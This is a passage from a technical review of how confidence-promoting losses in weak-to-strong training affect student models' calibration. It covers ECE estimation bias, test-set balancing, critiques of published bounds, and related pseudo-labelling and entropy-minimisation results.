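| The same, agreement | +0.003 | +0.019 | +0.068 |
| The same, disagreement | −0.090 | −0.055 | +0.055 |
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.065 |
| Brier score | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| Calibration part of the Brier score | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0043 |
| Log loss | 0.425 | 0.423 | 0.445 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

At α = 0.75 the ECE is 0.75 · 0.068 + 0.25 · 0.055 = 0.065. At α = 0.5 it is 0.75 · 0.003 + 0.25 · 0.090 = 0.025. ECE is lowest at α = 0.5, though only slightly, while the Brier score and log loss are lowest at α = 0.56, because they penalise one gap of 9 points more than two smaller ones. The total Brier score barely changes, since 0.1275 of it comes from accuracy alone, but its calibration part more than doubles between α = 0.5 and α = 0.75. The AUC is the same at every α and little better than guessing, so in this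 example changing α changes the level of the confidences but doesn't make the errors easier to find.

### Agreement and disagreement with the supervisor

At α = 0.5, the student is almost perfectly calibrated where it agrees with the supervisor, but underconfident by 9 points where it disagrees. The overall ECE still looks excellent at 0.025, because the disagreements are only a quarter of the questions and add just 0.0225 to it.

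Every report needs a separate line for calibration on the disagreements because the student's entire gain over its supervisor comes from them. In the example, the student is right on 80% of them and the supervisor on 20%, which accounts for the whole difference between the student's 85% accuracy and the supervisor's 70%. Calibration on the agreements can't substitute for this measurement, since the disagreements are also where someone who has both models must decide which one to believe, and where a confidence loss acts most strongly against the label.

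This split is still needed when predictions are binned by confidence, because agreements and disagreements overlap in confidence in real students. The bins would largely separate the two if students reached the optimum of the confidence loss exactly, since every agreement would then have higher confidence than every disagreement. Suppose a bin contains three agreements for every disagreement, with an average confidence of 0.85 in both groups, and the student is right on 92% of the agreements but only 64% of the disagreements. The bin's accuracy is 85%, so its gap is zero and its point on the diagram lies exactly on the diagonal. Separate diagrams would show that the student is overconfident by 21 points on the disagreements.

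Burns and colleagues saved the supervisor's test-set predictions, which are all this split requires, but they measured agreement separately on the questions the supervisor got right and those it got wrong. That works well for measuring how many errors the student copies, but it is misleading for calibration because it sorts the questions using their true answers. In the example, the student is right on only 67% of the questions the supervisor gets wrong. If the student's confidence were 0.867 on every agreement and 0.80 on every disagreement, it would match the student's accuracy in both groups. It would still average 0.82 on the questions the supervisor gets wrong, making the student look overconfident by almost 16 points.

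A developer can find the disagreements without any true answers, and can therefore collect trusted labels for more of them than a random sample would include. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 questions contains about 250 disagreements, which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the student's accuracy on them. Labelling 500 agreements and 500 disagreements instead reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. Measures for the whole set must then weight agreements at 75% and disagreements at 25%, their real shares.

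### Scoring against the supervisor's labels

When trusted labels are unavailable, scoring the student against held-out labels from the supervisor replaces the accuracy in every formula with the student's rate of agreement with the supervisor. That rate is 75% in the example. At α = 0.5 the student's average confidence is 0.83, so it appears overconfident by 8 points when it is actually underconfident by 2. A student that agreed with its supervisor on 90% of questions, with a confidence of 0.90, would look well calibrated however often the supervisor was wrong.

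The mistake is easy to spot in a table that includes the supervisor and splits the results by agreement. If the labels are the supervisor's own hardened predictions, the supervisor scores 100% and the student scores 0% on examples where the two disagree.

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, reports that calibration methods are more sensitive to label noise than network training is. The thesis corrects for the noise by estimating how true labels turn into wrong ones, for example with a fixed rate of confusion between each pair of classes. A weak supervisor's errors don't fit such a model well, because they concentrate on particular questions, often the hard ones. Even a few hundred trusted labels are therefore safer for measuring calibration than a large set of corrected weak labels.

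### Bins and small samples

A bin's accuracy is an estimate with a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n_m). In a bin of 100 answers with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 percentage points. ECE averages the absolute gaps between accuracy and confidence, so chance deviations don't cancel. With ten such bins, a perfectly calibrated student would have an expected ECE of about 0.03, more than the running example's 0.025 at α = 0.5.

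Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. On samples of 200 answers with 15 equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidences had a large estimated calibration error. The bias can also affect which recalibration method looks best. Choosing a method by standard ECE gave the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for only 3 of 10 image classifiers, while choosing by their own estimator did so for 7.

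Too few bins cause the opposite error, because overconfident and underconfident answers cancel inside a bin. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) describes this for image classifiers, whose confidences mostly fall into one or two of the usual 15 bins. A confident student has the same problem. At the optimum for α = 0.75, every answer on which it agrees with the supervisor has a confidence of at least 0.875, and only two of 15 equal-width bins cover that range. Bins with equal numbers of answers divide the crowded region more finely, and Roelofs and colleagues found that they gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins for every estimator that uses bins.

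Their own estimator increases the number of bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They justify this partly by the expectation that models trained with ordinary cross-entropy are more accurate when they are more confident. A confidence loss may break that assumption, because it can make the student more confident on questions that are harder for it. If true accuracy falls as confidence rises over some range, the method may stop at a few wide bins and miss the calibration error. The debiased estimator, which subtracts the error expected from chance in each bin, doesn't depend on the assumption. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the number of samples it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the standard estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of bins. Going from 10 bins to 40 therefore doubles the samples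 needed for the debiased estimator and quadruples them for the standard one.

Other work tries to choose the bins better or avoid them. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the bias and finds the number of bins that minimises those bounds. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted classifier. For the absolute error, this classifier only has to identify whether each probability is too high or too low, and its mistakes affect the estimate in proportion to how miscalibrated the model is at that point.

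Sampling noise makes a reliability diagram jagged, with gaps that change sign from bin to bin, and makes the ECE grow as the developer adds bins. To check for noise directly, the developer can keep the student's confidences, randomly mark each answer right or wrong according to its stated probability, compute the ECE, and repeat this a thousand times. If the measured ECE lies within the range of the simulated values, the data don't establish any miscalibration. For a student that is miscalibrated, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) develops a confidence interval for the squared version of ECE. Resampling the test set measures the variance of an estimate but doesn't remove its bias.

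### Balanced test sets

Burns and colleagues balanced their test sets as well as their training data. They dropped cases from the larger class when it exceeded 55%, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong options for multiple-choice questions. This makes accuracies easy to compare across datasets, but it changes what a probability means. In actual use, if a question has four options and one is right, only 25% of the options are correct. A probability of 0.9 for "yes" that was calibrated on balanced data corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, but the real odds are a third of that, 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. If only 5% of real cases are positive, the 0.9 should be 0.32.

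ECE computed from confidence can miss this error even on realistic data. For example, a student might answer "yes" and "no" equally often on a balanced test, be right 90% of the time for each answer, and always have confidence 0.9. When positives fall to 5% of cases, its "yes" answers are right 32% of the time and its "no" answers 99.4%. Its overall accuracy is still exactly 90%, so the ECE remains zero.

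The developer can see the error by binning by the probability of "yes" instead. The point at 0.9 then drops to 0.32 and the point at 0.1 to 0.006, and the average predicted probability of "yes" far exceeds the actual share of positives. A balanced test set hides this error. If the confidence loss also hardened half of every batch to "yes", then training and testing both assume that half the cases are positive. The developer can fix this by testing on the natural mix of cases, or by reweighting the test cases to match it if the true share of positives is known.

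### Hard questions

An average over all questions can hide serious overconfidence on the hard ones. In the earlier example, the student gives 0.78 to two equally common kinds of question and is right on 96% of one and 60% of the other. Its ECE is zero, but anyone who uses it mainly for the harder kind will find it overconfident by 18 points. A reliability diagram for all questions puts the student on the diagonal, while separate diagrams put it above the diagonal for the easier kind and below it for the harder kind.

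Splitting questions by difficulty requires a measure that doesn't depend on whether the student answered correctly. Otherwise the hard group will look overconfident because it was selected for the student's errors. Burns and colleagues rated a question's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently answers it correctly after training on true labels. The student should not be among those models, or the measure will depend on its answers. They also had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty. Its rankings matched human ratings fairly well on mathematics but not on some language tasks, where it rated long questions as hard even though the extra context may have made them easier for small models. Topic, source and length are cruder measures, but a developer can apply them without an extra model.

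### Early stopping

The choice of checkpoint affects every number above. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used accuracy on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training, which selects the checkpoint that best predicts the supervisor's answers. For large gaps between supervisor and student, stopping on true labels instead would have raised the naive student's PGR by 15 points and the confident student's by about 5. Comparing the two students at their weak-label checkpoints therefore mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the stopping rule.

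Calibration changes during training too. Yao and colleagues found that training students for more epochs brought both their accuracy and their ECE closer to the supervisor's, so longer training made some students less accurate but better calibrated. With the confidence loss, a checkpoint saved during the warm-up has trained only with α below its final value, and for that reason alone its probabilities may not look overconfident.

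Plotting accuracy, average confidence and ECE for each saved checkpoint shows whether confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off. If it does, the measured overconfidence depends mostly on when training stopped. The main comparison should use the checkpoint the developer would deploy, chosen by the same rule for both students. Also reporting results for the final checkpoint and for the checkpoint that performs best on the second trusted sample shows how much the rule matters.

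## What weak-to-strong studies have measured

To isolate the effect of a confidence loss on calibration, a study has to measure calibration in both a naive student and a confident one. The main weak-to-strong studies have made only parts of this comparison. Burns and colleagues trained both kinds of student and compared their accuracy. Yao and colleagues measured the ECE of students but trained them without a confidence loss. EleutherAI trained both kinds and compared a ranking score. Two more papers recommend other losses that can make students more confident. Xu and colleagues argue for students with low entropy, and Yao, Yang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue for reverse KL divergence.

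| Study | Losses for the student | Measures behind the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Cross-entropy, confidence loss | Accuracy, PGR, agreement with the supervisor |
| Yao and colleagues, on calibration | KL divergence | Accuracy, ECE |
| EleutherAI | Cross-entropy, confidence loss, entropy penalty, confidence window | AUC for telling "yes" from "no", PGR computed from it |
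| Yao and colleagues, on reverse KL | Reverse KL, reverse cross-entropy | Performance against ordinary KL, robustness to noisy labels |
| Xu and colleagues | Confidence loss, reverse cross-entropy and mixtures | Accuracy |

### Accuracy and agreement in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues judged their methods by accuracy. During development, they checked students against the correct answers many times, though they held out about half of the language tasks and their largest model, GPT-4. A version of the confidence loss that raised accuracy but pushed every confidence to 0.99 would have passed these checks. Even the evidence for its accuracy comes from the language tasks, since other methods did best on chess and on ChatGPT's preference data. They describe their methods as proofs of concept and don't recommend deploying them.

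Of their measures, agreement comes closest to calibration. On yes/no questions it supplies exactly half of what a calibration check needs. Let s be the supervisor's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the student repeats, and b the share of its wrong answers that the student repeats. A student that departs from a wrong answer to a yes/no question must be right, so

accuracy on disagreements = (1 − s)(1 − b) / [(1 − s)(1 − b) + s(1 − a)].

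Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of the questions, and the student repeats 90% of the supervisor's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They disagree on 22% of the questions, and the student is right on 68% of those (15 of the 22 percentage points). A calibrated student would have an average confidence of 0.68 on these disagreements. The agreement rates depend only on the chosen answers, so they would be the same whether the student's confidence on every disagreement was 0.68 or 0.99.

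The loss formula predicts that, at the optimum for α = 0.75, this student's confidence on the disagreements would be at least 0.75, so it would be overconfident there by at least 7 points. A real student may not reach that optimum, depending on its training. The accuracy calculation also has to use the rates for a single dataset, because rates averaged over many datasets don't generally give the average accuracy on disagreements.

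The weak supervisors' labels were typically well calibrated. This doesn't show that the students were too, because their accuracy differs from their supervisors'.

### The ECE of students trained without a confidence loss

The student ECE figures come from Yao and colleagues. Each item in their dataset, CAI-Harmless, is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. The model scores each answer, and the logistic function turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first answer is better. The students trained for one pass on the supervisor's soft labels with KL divergence as the loss, which has the same minimum as cross-entropy. Supervisors and students were small language models from two families, GPT-2 (four sizes) and Pythia (four sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters).

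Larger students tended to have a larger ECE. For a student of fixed size, ECE first fell and then rose as the supervisor grew. In a further experiment, the smallest model of each family supervised the three larger ones, and longer training lowered the students' accuracy and ECE. The largest GPT-2 student's accuracy fell below the smallest GPT-2 model's 90.95%.

The two supervisors in that experiment, trained on correct labels, had ECEs of 0.049 (Pythia-70M) and 0.042 (the smallest GPT-2). With 4,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 92%, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.01 by chance if the pairs fell evenly into ten bins. Both supervisors were therefore miscalibrated, but the difference of 0.007 between them could easily be noise. Small differences between the students could be noise too.

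ECE measures the size of miscalibration but not its direction, so the main result could reflect either overconfidence or underconfidence. Yao and colleagues point to the earlier finding that larger networks can have higher calibration error, and in that work the networks were overconfident. But the larger students could also be underconfident, because they usually surpass the supervisor's accuracy by more than smaller students do and may still keep its level of confidence.

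Underconfidence would also explain the results for longer training. As the student copies more of the supervisor's errors, it loses its extra accuracy, and the gap between accuracy and confidence closes. Underconfidence can also explain the U-shape. A larger supervisor leaves the student less accuracy to gain, which lowers the student's ECE until the student starts to inherit the supervisor's own calibration error. These explanations don't show that the students were underconfident. Computing average confidence minus accuracy for each student would show whether they were.

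Using a confidence loss to push students moderately towards confidence helps only if naive students are underconfident. The published ECE values are consistent with either underconfidence or overconfidence.

The order of the answers can also distort calibration measurements on preference data. In the paper's notation, the preferred answer always comes first, so the correct label is "first" for every pair. If the bins use the probability that the first answer is better, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, and a calibrated 0.7 looks 30 points too low. ECE computed from confidence is unaffected. Shuffling the order within each pair removes the problem.

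### The bound on the student's calibration error

Yao and colleagues interpret their experiments using their theorem, which limits the difference between a student's calibration error and its supervisor's. For the marginal calibration error (MCE), the limit is 2 · √(1 − e^(−d)), twice the limit for ECE, where d is the student's average KL divergence from the supervisor. A small example shows that this limit doesn't hold for every pair of models. If it did, a student that closely imitates a calibrated supervisor would have to be nearly calibrated itself.

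On a balanced set of yes/no questions, a supervisor that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with an MCE of 0, because half of the answers are "yes". Suppose the student always gives the correct class 0.51. Its divergence from the supervisor is −½ log(4 · 0.51 · 0.49), or about 0.0002, so the theorem's upper bound on its MCE is about 0.03. But the answer is always "yes" when the student gives "yes" 0.51, and always "no" when it gives "yes" 0.49. Each class contributes an error of 0.49, so the student's MCE is 0.98.

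A user would notice this miscalibration. The student's confidence is 0.51 and it is right every time, so it is underconfident by 49 points, which a reliability diagram would show with any choice of bins. A student that gave 0.51 to the wrong class every time would be just as close to the supervisor, and it would have an MCE of 1.02 and be overconfident by 51 points.

The supervisor's Brier score is 0.25, all of it from the part that depends on accuracy, while the student's is 0.2401, all of it from the calibration part. The scores are nearly equal even though the student is 50 points more accurate, because its confidence has not risen to match.

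In the second version of the paper, the mistake is in the opening lines of the proof, in Appendix B.3. The definition of MCE compares a probability F(x) with

P(y = 1 | F(x)),

the frequency of "yes" among all questions that receive the same probability. The proof replaces this with

P(y = 1 | x),

the chance that the answer to this particular question is "yes". The two can be far apart. For the supervisor that always gives 0.5, the first is 0.5, which matches its prediction. The second is 0 or 1, since each question has a definite answer, so every prediction is off by 0.5 for each of the two classes and the total error is 1. The appendix on related work distinguishes definitions of calibration that condition on the data from definitions that condition on the score, but the proof passes from one to the other as if they were equal.

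The rest of the proof is sound, so it still bounds the second kind of error. In the example, that error falls by 0.02, from 1 to 0.98, which is within the permitted 0.03. But the bound is of little use for judging calibration, because the measure counts all uncertainty about definite answers as error. Even a calibrated supervisor with a constant confidence of 0.7 has an error of 0.84.

Two extra assumptions would make the theorem true. The first is that questions given the same probability by the supervisor also have the same true chance of "yes". This makes the two kinds of error equal for the supervisor, which is enough for the upper bound. The lower bound needs the same assumption about the student. For questions with definite answers, all questions given the same probability would then need to have the same answer. A calibrated supervisor that gives 0.7 to a group containing 30% "no"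 answers violates this, so the assumption excludes the supervisors a developer would most want.

The other assumption is that the student only rescales the supervisor's probabilities, so two questions get the same probability from the student exactly when they get the same probability from the supervisor. Both models then sort the questions into the same groups, and the observed frequencies are identical. This covers the student that turns every confidence of 0.7 into 0.925. But such a student has no information beyond its supervisor's probabilities. A student becomes more accurate than its supervisor by separating questions to which the supervisor gives the same probability, and the theorem can fail when it does this.

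The failure can also occur at probabilities well away from one half, where a small change doesn't flip the answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" 0.7 on 1,000 questions and the answer is "yes" on 700 of them. A student gives 0.72 to those 700 and 0.68 to the other 300. Grouped by exact probability, the student's calibration error is 0.28 on the first group and 0.68 on the second, or 0.40 on average, while the theorem's bound is about 0.03. Yet an ordinary bin from 0.65 to 0.75 contains both groups, and its average prediction is 0.708 against a frequency of 0.70. The theorem is about exact probabilities and experiments measure ECE in bins, so a measured ECE within the bound doesn't confirm the theorem.

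### What remains of the theorem and its advice

Log loss does not jump in this way, and a valid bound exists for it. Suppose neither model ever gives the true answer a probability below γ. The logarithms of two such probabilities then differ by at most 1/γ times the difference between the probabilities themselves, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the average of that difference to √(d/2). This gives

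|log loss(student) − log loss(supervisor)| ≤ (1/γ) · √(d/2).

In the example with 0.5 and 0.51, the bound is 0.02 and the actual difference is 0.0198. Yao and colleagues state a result of this form as their Theorem 1, with a larger constant, (√2/γ) · log(1/γ). Their proof has a gap because it applies an inequality about one function to two different functions, but the shorter argument above still proves the result.

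The log-loss bound is least useful for highly confident students, where it matters most. A confidence-promoting loss pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, so γ shrinks and 1/γ grows. If γ is 0.001 and the divergence is only 0.01, the bound allows a difference of about 71, although the student's log loss can't exceed 6.9.

The theorem would also be true if calibration error were measured as the smallest average distance a model's probabilities would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. For the student that gives the correct class 0.51, this distance is at most 0.01, since moving every probability to 0.5 is enough. Two models' distances can't differ by more than their probabilities differ on average, so a student close to a calibrated supervisor always has a small distance. But users can't tell from the distance how to read the student's output, because this student is always right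 even though the nearby calibrated model gives 0.5 on every question.

Some of the paper's practical advice is still sensible, such as avoiding a badly calibrated supervisor. A student that reproduces the supervisor's probabilities exactly has the same ECE, and in the experiments longer training moved students' ECE towards the supervisor's. The experiments covered two families of small models on one dataset, and the students' lower ECE came with lower accuracy.

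However, a good fit to the weak labels is not evidence of calibration. In the example, the student has a cross-entropy of 0.6933 on the supervisor's labels and an ECE of 0.49, while a perfect copy of the supervisor would have a cross-entropy of 0.6931 and an ECE of zero. A developer watching the training loss would not notice this difference, and would need trusted labels to detect the miscalibration.

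### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI's replication used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, with α set to 0.5. EleutherAI trained on 25 datasets and set aside four on which the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999.

The confidence loss won on 16 of the remaining 21 datasets, but the statistical tests give weaker evidence for it than that count suggests. If each dataset were a coin toss, the probability of at least 16 wins would be about 1.3%. EleutherAI's tests, which also take the sizes of the differences into account, gave one-sided p-values of 0.135 for the mean and 0.079 for the median. On the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse, the differences must therefore have been large compared with its typical win. EleutherAI also note that Burns and colleagues had found little effect from this loss at comparable model sizes, so the replication is a weak test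 of its effect in larger students.

These comparisons use the AUC for telling "yes" from "no", which depends only on the order of the student's probabilities. EleutherAI also used AUC on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training. If the student's probabilities became far too extreme without changing order, neither the stopping decision nor the final score would change.

This blind spot matters even more for another of their experiments. They used the trained student to relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process once. PGR did not improve consistently. Their default loss included the confidence term, so each round could sharpen labels that an earlier round had already sharpened. At the optimum for α = 0.5, if the original supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.6, the first student gives it 0.8, the second 0.9 and the third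 0.95, provided each student keeps the answer. No step adds new evidence about the question. These numbers follow from the formula, and students that stop short of the optimum would sharpen less.

EleutherAI tried a third approach, the confidence window, which trains with plain cross-entropy but only on examples where the student's probability is close to one half. They set the width of the window from the median confidence of the weak labels. Once the student is sure enough about an example, training on it stops, so the supervisor's label can no longer pull that prediction back, though the loss doesn't reward confidence directly. A student that became confident in a wrong answer early on would get no correction from that example. Neither the window nor the entropy penalty was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

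They conclude that someone supervising a more capable model needs a validation set with more reliable labels than the supervision provides, because results varied so much between datasets. Their argument is about whether the student generalises as intended, but it applies equally to the calibration of the student's probabilities.

### Reverse KL and students with low entropy

Yao and colleagues' paper on reverse KL starts from the difference between the two directions of KL divergence. Ordinary (forward) KL heavily penalises a student that gives almost no probability to a class with substantial probability under the supervisor. This pushes the student to spread its probability over all such classes, including the supervisor's errors, which is called mass-covering. Reverse KL penalises the student for placing probability where the supervisor places almost none, but lets it drop some of the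 classes to which the supervisor gives probability. They expect this zero-forcing effect to make the student less likely to overfit unreliable labels.

In one set of weak-to-strong experiments, reverse KL and reverse cross-entropy beat the ordinary losses in most settings and held up better when labels were noisy. These results are about performance, and an accuracy table that groups the two losses together doesn't show that only reverse KL is minimized by matching the supervisor's soft label.

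A theorem in the paper on calibration seems to offer more. Under reverse KL, it guarantees that

error(student) ≤ error(supervisor) − disagreement,

where the errors are KL divergences from the truth and the disagreement is the student's own KL divergence from the supervisor. The theorem requires that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, as when training changes only a final linear layer, and that this set contains the true function. A second version relaxes that requirement and adds error terms.

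This guarantee applies to a regression setting in which each model's outputs over all inputs add up to 1, not to the probability of an answer to a single question. Doubling all of a model's raw outputs would leave its normalised outputs unchanged, so the guarantee can't be used to detect outputs that are too high by the same factor on every input. In simulations with 100 tasks, the student's gain was close to its disagreement with the supervisor, as the theorem suggests. The pattern was nearly the same for forward KL, so the simulations give little reason to prefer either direction of KL.

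Xu and colleagues also tie the student's gain to this disagreement, which they call misfit, and their theory doesn't require a convex set of student functions. They define risk as an expected Bregman divergence, one of a family of losses that includes squared error and KL divergence. With KL divergence, the risk depends on the student's probabilities as well as its answers, and overconfidence raises it. But their test results for the confidence loss and related losses on human preferences are accuracies. Log loss can rise even when accuracy improves, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the risk in the theory has fallen.

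Disagreement caused by a confidence term also doesn't necessarily mean the student has improved. Suppose a calibrated supervisor assigns probability 0.7 to each of its answers and is right on 70% of them. A student keeps every answer but raises the confidence to 0.925, the optimum of the confidence loss at α = 0.75. Its reverse KL divergence from the supervisor is 0.15. If disagreement measured improvement, the student's log loss would be at least 0.15 lower than the supervisor's. Instead it is higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.61. The guarantees don't apply because this student didn't minimise the divergence they assume. A developer who trains with a confidence loss therefore can't use the student's distance from the supervisor as a sign of progress.

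Their argument that lower entropy favours generalisation is limited as evidence in a similar way. A student can have low entropy because it has learned to tell the cases apart, which justifies its high confidence, or because the loss pushed its probabilities towards the extremes. Accuracy can be the same either way, so distinguishing the two requires measuring calibration.

### The missing comparison

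These ECE figures come from students trained without a confidence loss, and the results for confidence-promoting losses cover only accuracy or ranking. So these results can't show whether the confidence loss makes calibration worse in practice, or by how much. Yao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not studied calibration enough in weak-to-strong training.

The comparison would take little work. EleutherAI have published their code, and their test sets have correct labels. Someone repeating their runs would only need to save the test probabilities of the student trained with cross-entropy and the student trained with the confidence loss, then compute the signed gap, ECE and log loss for each. Both students are already trained on the same weak labels.

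The choice of dataset could decide the result. The numbers below are invented, but the accuracies are close to those on CAI-Harmless, an easy dataset, and HH-RLHF, a hard one. The numbers are based on the assumptions that all students on a task are equally accurate, that the naive student keeps its supervisor's average confidence, and that the other two students reach the optimum of the confidence loss.

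| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Students' accuracy | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Supervisor's average confidence | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Supervisor's average probability for the student's answer | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, naive student | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| The same, α = 0.5 | 0.00 | +0.12 |
| The same, α = 0.75 | +0.03 | +0.22 |

On the easy task, CAI-Harmless, the confidence loss with α = 0.5 eliminates the average error, and even α = 0.75 leaves a smaller error than naive training. On the hard task, HH-RLHF, these settings make the student overconfident by 12 and 22 points, respectively. The confidence loss could therefore reasonably appear to improve calibration in a study that used only CAI-Harmless and to worsen it in one that used only HH-RLHF.

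## Evidence from related methods that train on a model's own predictions

There are no direct measurements of how the confidence loss affects calibration, but researchers have measured calibration for several other methods that train a model on its own predictions. Most of these methods made models more accurate. Many also made them overconfident, though some lowered calibration error.

### Pseudo-labels in image classification

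Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Pseudo-labelling fills in the missing labels with the classifier's own predictions. In *Do not trust what you trust*, Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) examined three such methods, FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch. In each, the classifier predicts a class for a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If the probability of that class passes a threshold, the method sets that probability to 1 and uses the result as the label for a heavily altered copy of the same image.

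Mishra and colleagues explain the resulting overconfidence using two measures of uncertainty: Shannon entropy, which is the H(p) in the entropy penalty, and min-entropy, which is −log of the largest class probability. For a yes/no prediction of 0.7, they are 0.61 and 0.36 respectively. Both reach zero only when one class has probability 1. If the classifier predicts the same class for both copies of an image, the cross-entropy against the pseudo-label equals the min-entropy of the prediction for the second copy. After some training, it did so for more than 80% of the unlabelled images in use. The researchers conclude that pseudo-labelling is roughly supervised training plus a term that minimises min-entropy.

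The second term of the confidence loss has the same form. With a threshold of one half, it equals −log max(f, 1 − f), the min-entropy of the student's prediction.

Mishra and colleagues consider min-entropy more harmful than Shannon entropy because it pushes hard on uncertain predictions and can lock in early mistakes. For a yes/no prediction of 0.55, the slope with respect to the log-odds is 0.45 for min-entropy and 0.05 for Shannon entropy. For predictions above about 0.78, Shannon entropy has the steeper slope, so their concern applies mainly to uncertain predictions. Pseudo-labelling uses a threshold to filter out many of these. The confidence loss has no such filter, though its warm-up keeps its effect weak early in training.

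They trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (objects and animals in 100 and ten classes, respectively) and EuroSAT (satellite images), using between 20 and 400 labelled images. On CIFAR-100, all three methods were more accurate but worse calibrated than a classifier trained on the labelled images alone. They then added a penalty for when the top class's raw score exceeds the others by more than a fixed margin, applied only to images where the model predicted the same class for both copies.

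The table gives the results for CIFAR-100 with 200 labels. Each value in the confidence columns is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the average confidence if the classifier is overconfident in every bin.

| Method | Error | ECE | Confidence | Error with penalty | ECE with penalty | Confidence with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 31.3% | 0.278 | 96.5% | 27.6% | 0.216 | 94.0% |
| FlexMatch | 28.3% | 0.220 | 93.7% | 26.5% | 0.197 | 93.3% |
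| FreeMatch | 23.9% | 0.183 | 94.4% | 21.4% | 0.149 | 93.5% |

A model that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above its error rate, and FixMatch came within 4 points of that limit. Its average confidence was close to 100%, but almost a third of its answers were wrong.

The penalty lowered ECE in all 18 combinations of method, dataset and number of labels, and lowered error in 16. This gives only limited support to the min-entropy explanation, because ECE in the table fell mostly through better accuracy, and average confidence dropped by only 0.4 to 2.5 points. STL-10 with 40 labels is better evidence. FreeMatch's ECE fell there from 0.105 to 0.037 while its error fell by less than 2 points, so most of the improvement in ECE came from lower confidence.

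Hardening can't be the only cause either. SimMatch, a similar method that keeps its pseudo-labels soft, still had an ECE of 0.096 with an error of 15.5% on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 labels. When a pseudo-label is correct, the loss is the same as with a true label, and training on true labels also pushes predictions towards certainty. Measuring how much overconfidence comes from wrong pseudo-labels would require a comparison with a classifier trained on true labels for all the images, rather than one trained on 200 images.

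### Entropy minimisation at test time

Test-time adaptation updates a trained classifier on the unlabelled images it is used on, such as photographs with noise or blur absent from its training data. Tent, a widely used method, minimises the Shannon entropy of the classifier's predictions. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports error and ECE for Tent and three later methods on ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs.

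| Method | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.8% | 0.053 |
| Tent | 51.0% | 0.126 |
| SAR | 45.2% | 0.103 |
| ViDA | 43.4% | 0.146 |
| Ranked entropy minimisation | 39.2% | 0.087 |

Tent raised the classifier's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and more than doubled its ECE. The unadapted classifier's average confidence was at most 49.5%, the sum of its accuracy and ECE. If Tent's calibration errors were all overconfidence, its average confidence was 61.6%. In that case, confidence rose by at least 12 points while accuracy rose by less than 5. All four methods ended with a higher ECE than the unadapted classifier, but the most accurate of the four had the lowest ECE, so higher accuracy didn't always come with worse calibration.

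The damage to calibration can grow with training. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tracked Tent's calibration error on small images with added noise and found that it rose steadily to three times its initial level, even though the type of noise never changed. The damage can also be worst on the hardest cases. In *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025), entropy minimisation raised confidence at every level of corruption, and more steeply when the corruption was more severe. The confidence floor has a similar weakness on hard questions.

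Researchers disagree about whether better selection of images could fix this. *COME* (2024) tried adapting only on the images with the lowest entropy, and concluded that entropy minimisation is unsound in principle. That conclusion doesn't extend to all training without labels. EATA-C, described in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), uses a consistency loss and separates model uncertainty from data uncertainty. It raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.8% to 65.9% and lowered ECE from 0.075 to 0.033. The harm from entropy minimisation can be small in absolute terms. In *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (2022), the entropy-based method SHOT had an ECE of 0.030, compared with 0.0065 for the paper's alternative.

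### Language models rewarded for their own certainty

Reinforcement learning can also train a language model without correct answers. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score comes from the model itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scores based on certainty from scores based on agreement between responses. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses certainty, measured by how far the model's probabilities for the next word are from uniform. A common agreement score rewards responses that give the majority answer.

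Such training can improve accuracy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found gains across several model families when low entropy was the only reward, though some of the largest came from models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. He et al. argue that all these rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps if the model tends to prefer correct answers and fails badly if it doesn't. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method, although training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

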